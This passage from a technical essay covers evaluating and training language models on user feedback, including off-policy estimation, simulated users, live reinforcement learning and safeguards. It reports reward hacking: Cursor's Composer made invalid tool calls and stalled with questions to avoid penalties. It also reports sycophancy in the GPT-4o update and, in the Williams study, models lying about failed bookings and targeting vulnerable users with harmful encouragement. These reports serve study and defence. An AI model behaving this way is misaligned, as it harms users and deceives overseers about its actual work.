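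An average can also hide poor results for one group. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people complete retail customer-service tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants overall, 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among African American Vernacular English speakers aged 55 and over, the rate was 33.4%. That figure comes from 22 people with four tasks each, so its margin of error is about ten points. The lowest of several measured rates also tends to fall below that group's true rate. If five groups of that size all had a true success rate of 50%, the lowest measured rate would average about 44%. The developer should specify the groups in advance and retest the one with the lowest rate on new people.

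An evaluation should report compute alongside these results, including the time spent on candidate responses that training discards. AERO and SEA reduced labeling, but each used more than twice the GPU-hours of online DPO.

### What can stand in for regret

Nobody can observe regret on real users, because it compares each answer with the best possible one, which is unknown. The difference in regret between two schedules is easier to estimate. On the same prompts, the value of the best response cancels:

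$$\mathrm{Reg}_1(T) - \mathrm{Reg}_2(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,r(x_t, y_t^{(2)}) - r(x_t, y_t^{(1)})\,\big]$$

A developer can measure each schedule against a fixed baseline, such as the policy now in service, and compare the totals. This shows which schedule loses less, but not how far either is from the best.

In a pilot with live users, the developer can keep a share of traffic on the old policy, so that the same changes in users' tastes affect both policies' ratings. But with 10,000 rated answers, 5% of them from the old policy, the standard error of the difference in approval is about 0.022, so the pilot can't reliably detect a difference smaller than 0.045. Few users leave ratings, so collecting 10,000 could take over a million answers.

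The designer of a simulator can compute regret exactly, but only for the simulated users, by writing the reward function and looking up the best response.

### Estimating a new policy from the log

Inverse propensity weighting estimates a new policy's value from feedback on an old one. It gives each logged rating $r_i$ a weight, the probability of the response under the new policy $\pi$ divided by its probability (the propensity) under the logging policy:

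$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Suppose the logging policy gave long answers 20% of the time and the new policy would give them 80% of the time. Users approve of 70% of long answers and 50% of short ones. A long answer gets a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$ and a short one $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. In 1,000 ratings, 200 long answers received 140 approvals and 800 short ones received 400, so the average approval rate in the log is 0.54. The weighted estimate is $(4 \times 140 + 0.25 \times 400)/1{,}000 = 0.66$, which equals the new policy's expected approval rate.

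The estimate is right on average but noisy, because the 200 long answers account for most of the total weight. Its standard error is 0.043, compared with 0.015 for 1,000 fresh ratings of the new policy, so the log is only about as precise as 120 fresh ratings. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $n$ (self-normalising) lowers the standard error to 0.026. If the log had contained equal numbers of long and short answers, the self-normalised standard error would have been 0.017. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows how much the choice of logging policy matters with an example in which logging actions uniformly at random often gave estimates near 0 or 1 from 1,000 samples. A developer who expects to evaluate later policies should plan the log with them in mind.

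The method suits systems that choose from a short list. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applied it to a policy that picked a tool and a style for each turn. Weights rarely became extreme, and a cap of 50 affected at most 0.29% of them. The paper also corrected for differences in how often users leave ratings, by dividing each rating by the user's estimated probability of leaving one. This correction can miss the most obvious bias, which is that satisfaction affects who leaves a rating. If satisfied users rate twice as often as dissatisfied ones, a true approval rate of 0.66 appears to be 0.80, and the correction can't remove this error when the probabilities are estimated without data on satisfaction.

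### Why whole responses are harder

The weight for a free-text response is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. Suppose that at each token the new policy raises the probability of one of two options from 60% to 71%. The average squared weight is then 1.05 for one token and $1.05^T$ for $T$ independent tokens. The table shows the effective sample size of a log of 1,000 responses.

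| Tokens per response | Average squared weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 610 |
| 50 | 11 | 87 |
| 100 | 130 | 8 |
| 200 | 17,000 | Under 1 |

At 200 tokens, a typical weight is about 0.004, although the average is still 1. Most logs would therefore give an estimate that is far too low, and a few would give one that is far too high.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested the method on 4,961 prompts, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the logging policy. For policies that differed from the logging policy, the effective sample size was under 1% of the log. An identical copy should have had a weight of 1 on every response, but its effective sample size was only 26% of the log because the computed probabilities were unreliable. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the estimates then ranked only 47% of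 pairs of policies correctly, about as well as guessing. Smoothing evens out the weights but can't supply responses that the log lacks, and only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were typical of the policies that differed.

The estimator in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) has the same limit. It replaces the plain average with a formula that very large weights can't dominate, which reduces variance but adds some bias.

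Another approach compares responses by meaning instead of probability. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, have an AI judge score the new policy's responses, then use human ratings of old responses to correct the judge:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat g(\tilde y_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[r_i - \hat g(y_i)\big]$$

Here $\hat g$ is the judge's score, $\tilde y_j$ are the new responses and $y_i$ are the old, rated ones. In the simplest version, $w_i$ is the share of new responses that are closer in meaning to $y_i$ than to any other rated response. These weights add up to 1, so none can exceed 1. In a test that estimated GPT-4's win rate from human judgments of other models, the average error was 0.049. Adding estimated probability weights to the same judge scores gave an error of 0.088, and using those weights alone gave 0.414.

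The method assumes that the judge makes similar errors on similar responses. This assumption can fail when a small difference in wording is important. For example, two file-recovery answers that differ only in one wrong menu name have nearly the same embedding. An error of 0.049 is as large as the final difference between the two invented schedules. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) uses similarity between sentences for a smaller task, choosing prompts for a frozen model.

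For free text, generating new responses and paying for labels on a sample is usually better. Landesberg and Narayan had a cheap judge score every new response and an expensive one score a small share, then fitted a curve from the cheap scores to the expensive ones. This ranked 94% of pairs of policies correctly. The raw cheap scores ranked 91% correctly, but their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. The result is encouraging, but the expensive judge was GPT-5 rather than a person, and four of the ten pairs included a policy designed to be unhelpful, which is easy to rank last.

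### Simulated users

Simulated users tend to be easier to serve than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people replaced the simulated customers in a customer-service benchmark. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% for people, and 1% were short, compared with 29% for people. The best of 31 simulators scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of how closely they resembled people, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. A prompt written to fix the observed differences lowered one simulator's score from 70.9 to 64.6.

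Changing the simulator can also affect results more than changing the schedule. Seshadri and colleagues tested the same agent with four different models simulating the user, and its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Their simulator was least accurate for the group that the agent served worst. Success rates with simulated users differed from those with real users by an average of 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for African American Vernacular English speakers.

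Some of that error probably comes from the method. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five simulated runs both to sort tasks by success and as the simulator's prediction. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time, and when it does, it looks harder than it is. But both groups drew on the same pool of tasks, so the method doesn't readily explain the difference between the groups. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on a simulator to find the worst result across groups.

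*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a more favourable result from 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. Simulators given a profile of the user reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, such simulators order about three pairs in four the same way people do. That is accurate enough to rule out poor schedules, but not to choose between two close ones.

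The most direct test of a simulator is whether an assistant trained on it does better with people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant on different simulators, then had 283 people use them for writing tasks. The copy trained on a model that simply role-played a user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people saw no improvement. The copy trained on a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%.

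| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with a held-out simulator | Wins against the untrained assistant, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained on the role-playing user | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Tests with the role-playing user did not distinguish the two trained assistants, but tests with a simulator that neither had trained on did, so Suh and colleagues recommend testing across simulators. Yet even with that simulator, the first trained assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, a gain that people did not notice. The tasks differed between the tests, but the result is still a reason not to treat a higher simulated score as an improvement for users.

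Fine-tuning on real messages doesn't always produce a better simulator. The four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2, apparently because they struggled to follow detailed customer instructions. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing systems widely in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to see whether the ranking holds.

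### Simulated raters

How well an AI judge agrees with people depends on the question. Researchers often measure this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge decided whether a response broke a specific written rule. It agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), nearly as often as people agreed with one another (88.9%, kappa 0.76). Vaguer qualities are harder to judge. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations between AI and human ratings of single responses that ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

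An AI judge can give the same average score as human raters while disagreeing with them about individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, people gave its answers an average of 1.63 for staying with the source text and GPT-5.4 gave 1.67, but the kappa for their agreement was only 0.40. For correctness, kappa was 0.14. Such a judge might estimate a model's average score adequately but still be a poor source of training labels, which have to be right about individual responses.

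A developer can correct a judge's average rating by having people rate a sample of the responses, then adding the mean difference between the ratings (human minus judge) to the judge's mean over all responses. Suppose people approve of 66% of answers and the judge makes equally many errors in each direction. If the judge agrees with people on 87% of answers, a correction based on 200 human ratings gives an estimate about as precise as 340 human ratings alone. If agreement falls below about 78%, the corrected estimate is less precise than the 200 human ratings alone. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking 50 to 200 labels for every new policy, because a correction that works for one policy can fail for another. Their corrected estimate for a deliberately unhelpful policy was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

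Evaluation becomes circular when the same model supplies the training signal and judges the result. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained student models on data from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had both models judge the students. They measured how far a student's win rate under its own judge exceeded its average win rate under the two judges, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own judge and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average.

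| Link between the training data and the judge | Average excess |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers that the student imitated | 23.6% |
| A different model from the judge's own series wrote them | 8.9% |
| The judge chose between pairs of answers for DPO | 5.2% |

The excess depends on the pair of models and was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so instructing them to be fair is unlikely to help. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style roughly halved the excess for GPT and Gemini, which suggests that style causes much of it.

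The DPO figure is the closest match for the schedules compared here, but it may be too low because Li and colleagues trained on a fixed set of choices, whereas an online schedule optimises against the same judge in every round. The results of Asghari and colleagues have this weakness, since the same simulator labelled the data and scored the policies. Singhal and colleagues also scored policies with the reward model that labelled their data, but they added an outside judge.

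### A fair comparison

Before believing that one schedule beats another, a developer should check the following:

1. Every schedule had the same number of human labels, including any used for tuning or for choosing a checkpoint.
2. Every schedule had the same compute, or the comparison reports both costs. A method that saves labels by generating 20 candidates per prompt should also face a simpler method with the same GPU-hours.
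3. The offline baseline received as much tuning as the new method. Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning offline DPO and got much higher scores from it than earlier papers had. Online DPO still won, which makes their result more convincing than a win over default settings.
4. Each schedule ran with several random seeds. AERO's lead of 0.2 points over SEA on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, had a standard error of about 0.7 points over three seeds. Singhal and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter runs used one seed each, so they can't show whether a small gap would recur.
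5. The comparison includes periodic retraining as well as offline training.
6. The final judge had no part in training, and people checked a sample of its verdicts, with enough from each user group to compare them.
7. The report separates measurements from extrapolation. A chart should mark where the data end, and a projected saving, such as Asghari and colleagues' thousandfold one, should come with a range from several plausible curves.

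## Updating a model on live users

Training directly on live users avoids the errors of simulated users, but it exposes people to every policy tried during training, including the bad ones. Users receive the poor responses from early rounds, and their reactions serve as the reward.

### One production cycle

Cursor trains Composer, the coding model in its editor, partly on what users do with its answers. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the cycle:

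1. The current version of Composer works for users, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor's software turns these records, which run to billions of tokens per cycle, into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, the new version goes live and the cycle starts again.

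The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say the rewards are still noisy enough to need large batches, and that older data would make it easier to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps. A short cycle is possible because users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. As coding agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer, since users will judge finished work.

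Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The company reported these figures itself, without starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If 10% of conversations had a dissatisfied follow-up before the update and the change is relative, the new rate is about 9.7%. Reliably detecting a difference that small takes roughly 140,000 conversations on each version. Cursor has enough traffic for that, but a small company probably doesn't.

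### Two exploits

Composer learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that a success scores 1 and a failure −1, so an attempt with success probability $p$ scores $2p - 1$ on average. If examples with broken calls are discarded, they count as 0, so a broken call scores better than a real attempt whenever $p$ is below one half. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, it can never score better than a real attempt.

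In the other exploit, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and a question contains no code to penalise. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, though the account doesn't explain how.

Some requests are ambiguous, so penalising every question would be a poor fix. A developer could instead score the work that follows the user's reply and subtract 0.1 for the user's time. Suppose a correct edit scores 1 and an incorrect one scores −1. If asking raises the chance of a correct edit from 40% to 80%, the expected score before the deduction rises from −0.2 to 0.6, so the model should ask. If asking raises the chance from 90% to 92%, the score rises by only 0.04, so the model should make the edit without asking.

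Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with on live users because they want their work done, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. This argument is reasonable for exploits like these, which leave tasks unfinished, but it doesn't cover exploits that users enjoy.

Simulated training has similar problems. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began to leave long reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal during training in simulated coding sessions. The team added rewards to correct these behaviors. Cursor also reports unexpected reward hacking in the synthetic tasks used to train its later model, Composer 2.5.

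### Who reacts, and what silence means

Estimates of how often users give feedback depend heavily on what counts as feedback. In the study of follow-up messages cited at the start, Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. For *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to search nearly 149,000 multi-turn WildChat conversations for satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and found either in only 12.8%. Liu and colleagues also counted rephrased requests and requests for more detail, which many people would consider ordinary conversation.

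Automatic detection of feedback adds its own errors. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on fully labelled conversations, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Unhappy users are also more likely to give feedback. In the WildFeedback data, 2.5 times as many conversations contained dissatisfaction as satisfaction. This makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 people ask the file-recovery assistant for help and 700 get a good answer. If 5% of those 700 say thanks and 30% of the other 300 complain, the log has 35 positive reactions, 90 complaints and 875 silences. The true approval rate is 70%, but the estimate would be 28% if we ignored silence and 91% if we counted it as approval.

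Complaints can also fall without the answers improving. If the assistant's bad answers become more convincing, so that only 10% of the 300 people who get them complain, complaints drop from 90 to 30 but just as many people get bad answers. Cursor's measure of dissatisfied follow-ups has this weakness. Whether users keep an edit in their code is probably a better signal, because they have to work with the code they keep, but they also keep code with bugs they haven't noticed.

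Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that preceded positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random prompts in both sets of chat logs they studied. In logs from Chatbot Arena, where people come to compare models, many of these users were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

### Training on feedback from conversations

Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on WildChat feedback in several ways. The simplest used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which trains on single responses marked good or bad, so it doesn't need paired responses. The other methods trained the models to imitate new answers written by GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model.

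| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Responses marked by user reaction (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

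Most of Mistral's gain came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no user feedback. Showing the stronger model the user's complaint improved Mistral's results on MT-Bench's 80 short questions but worsened them on WildBench's longer tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

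Shi and colleagues got better results with a different method. GPT-4 summarised what each dissatisfied user seemed to want, then wrote a new response with that summary as an instruction. Each DPO pair had the new response as the preferred one and the response that had dissatisfied the user as the rejected one. In a second version, the model being trained wrote both responses. The dataset has 20,281 examples.

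Training on WildFeedback with responses written by GPT-4 raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates of three small models by about 11 points on average. Shi and colleagues also trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a set of prompts for which GPT-4 wrote and judged the answers without any user feedback. WildFeedback's average lead over this control was only 1.1 points, and UltraFeedback did better for one of the models, Qwen 2. When the models wrote their own training responses, the lead was 2.5 points. Even that lead may not come from the user feedback, because the two datasets also use different prompts.

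Neither study shows a large benefit from user feedback, and both used a language model to judge the results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that such judges often miss corrections that a model could make only with the user's help. They also found that saying only that an answer was wrong gave about a third of the improvement that a full explanation gave. A thumbs-down may therefore help much less than a sentence of explanation.

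### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

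A small example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs score them 0.5 and 0.9. With weight $w$ on thumbs and $1 - w$ on the main signal, the totals are

$$\text{frank: } 0.8 - 0.3w, \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.3w$$

so the flattering answer wins once $w$ exceeds one third. Three changes that each add 0.12 to $w$ would all pass if tested separately. Together they bring it to 0.36.

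OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic, and that night OpenAI changed its system prompt to limit the damage. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

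More users in the A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured the same approval that had caused the problem.

### Targeting susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this failure with simulated users. They started with a safety-trained, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each round, they had it talk to the simulated users, used another model to decide how those users would rate the conversations, and trained the Llama model with KTO on the best- and worst-rated ones.

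Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- When users in a therapy-like chat wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, the model encouraged them.
- When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful for the first time, the model left out the bad consequences.
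- When users asked political questions, the model agreed with even their most extreme views.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

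When approval is the reward, successful learning leads to this kind of targeting. Suppose most users approve of sound advice 70% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while the gameable 2% approve of sound advice 30% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice produces an approval rate of 69.2%. Giving harmful encouragement only to the gameable users raises it to 70.4%. This targeting policy has zero regret as defined earlier, so a better learning algorithm would only find it faster, and an A/B test would show it as an improvement of 1.2 percentage points.

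The main limitation is that no real people took part. The descriptions of gameable users usually called them gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to recognise. However, Williams and colleagues report similar results without such explicit clues. They also call the setting about first-time harmful choices unrealistic. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce targeting that nobody intended. Larger models of another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

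### Countermeasures

Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, which persisted even when they made up 75% of the data. The examples did raise the model's scores on safety benchmarks, making it look safer than it was. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

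Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each training round. This often helped but sometimes made the harmful behaviour subtler. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer people away from booking at all. A language model could usually spot harmful behaviour in the therapy and political settings, but it often missed the subtler manipulation in the other two settings.

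The findings of Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that judges can also reject real corrections, so a developer should have people check a sample of what a filter keeps and what it removes.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. The last change addresses the mistake most directly. Long-term satisfaction is a better target in principle, but it takes too long to measure to train a model that changes every few hours. It may also fail in a similar way, since the hearts that Meta trained on were correlated with users coming back.

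### Learning after deployment without ratings

A system can also learn from use without asking whether people liked its answers. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, defines continual learning as using interactions and feedback to update a model's weights, information stored outside the model, or both. Two methods from 2026 update the weights.

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, turn experience into written notes and then train the model to behave as if it had read them:

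1. The deployed model works in its environment and collects transcripts.
2. The model reads the transcripts one at a time and adds general lessons to a set of notes $e$.
3. In training, the model sees part of another transcript, $x$, and writes the next response, $y$, without the notes. A frozen copy of the model does see the notes and supplies the target probabilities.
4. The updated model goes back into service, and the process repeats.

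Training minimises the average difference between the two models over the tokens of the response:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

This method resembles that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, but it uses general notes instead of one user's complaint. Dong and colleagues tested it on two small puzzle games without telling the model the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target.

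| First-round result | In the prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, no experience | 7.5% | – |
| Sokoban, raw transcripts | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Sokoban, notes | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, no experience | 7.3% | – |
| Frozen Lake, a larger model's notes | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Frozen Lake, the model's own notes | 23.8% | 31.1% |

The notes helped much more than raw transcripts, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned more from its own notes than from notes written by a 4-billion-parameter model. Training the model on its own responses largely preserved its ability to follow unrelated instructions, but training it to imitate responses written with access to the notes weakened that ability.

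The method needs no numerical reward, but the games show clearly whether a move led to the goal or into a hole, and users rarely give such clear feedback. If a pleased reply were the only evidence of success, the notes could come to include advice to flatter users, and training would build that behavior into the model's weights.

*CLaaS* (continual learning as a service; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward from an automatic checker. The system sits behind an ordinary chat interface. One processor serves the model while another trains an adapter, a small set of added weights. Each new version of the adapter is loaded without interrupting service. The system reuses each conversation for a limited number of updates before discarding it.

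The test had 100 scenarios in which another model acted as an attacker and tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model break the rules it had been given. The attacker adapted as Qwen improved. In the table, "new scenarios" covers those Qwen hadn't yet trained on, while "all scenarios" shows how its final version did on all 100.

| Method | New scenarios | All scenarios | Lost on earlier scenarios |
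|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% | – |
| Past examples in the prompt | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

Self-distillation, which learns from text feedback much as Dong and colleagues' training step does, performed best. Its headline score of 75.2% includes scenarios it had trained on, so 61.2% is a fairer guide to new attacks. With REINFORCE++, another reinforcement learning method, reusing conversations improved results until each was kept for 25 updates, after which training became unstable. Self-distillation remained stable at 50 updates.

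Both methods suit tasks where something other than the user, such as a software test, can confirm success. For advice, tone or explanation, a developer still has to rely on people's reactions. Neither method has evidence from real users yet.

### Safeguards, in order

A developer should first release each new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%. Assigning versions by user rather than by conversation keeps each person on the same version. If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no serious failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But if 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, only about 60 of those conversations involve them, so the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 5%. Reviewers should therefore read extra conversations from users who seem vulnerable.

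The developer should also keep some users on an older version for several weeks. A five-hour cycle produces about 34 versions a week. If each were 0.1% worse than the last, comparing consecutive versions probably wouldn't show it, but quality would fall by about 3.3% in a week. Comparing the latest version with one from a month ago would reveal the decline.

Every new version should pass regression tests before it goes live. Some tests should use pairs of prompts that differ only in how the user is described, to check that someone who seems dependent gets the same safety advice as someone who doesn't. Company benchmarks can be narrow. CursorBench, for example, uses tasks from Cursor's own engineers, who may not work like its customers. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Twenty tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce an average of one false alarm per version. At a 0.1% rate,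 there would be about one every 50 versions, or one every ten days if five versions are tested a day.

Once a version is live, the developer should track how often it does things that the reward doesn't measure well, such as asking questions, making edits, calling tools incorrectly or agreeing with the user. If 60% of responses normally contain an edit, and each version has 10,000 independent responses, a drop of about two percentage points would be three standard errors, which is large enough to investigate. Cursor caught the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate.

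The developer needs to have a rollback ready before anything goes wrong. OpenAI took about three days to recognise its problem and another day to restore the old model fully. If a model is updated every five hours, three days would produce about 14 more versions, all built on the faulty one, so the developer needs to keep every recent version and restore the last sound one. The team should also set aside the feedback collected since that version and correct the reward before training again, or the same behaviour is likely to return. Someone on duty should be authorised to stop updates without first proving that approval has fallen.

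The developer has to settle consent and privacy before collecting any data. WildChat users got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations, but Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data could still leak private information. The developer should ask users for permission to train on their conversations and, separately, for permission to give them experimental versions, as OpenAI plans to do with an opt-in test group. Users who agree may differ from those who don't, so the developer should check that the model works for both.

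Deleting a conversation from storage doesn't remove what the model learned from it. If the developer keeps a record of which conversations went into each update, they can go back to an earlier version and retrain without the deleted ones. This takes less compute if only an adapter has changed. Conversations about a personal crisis are best left out of the reward, because the user's approval is a poor measure of good advice in a crisis and a mistake can do serious harm.
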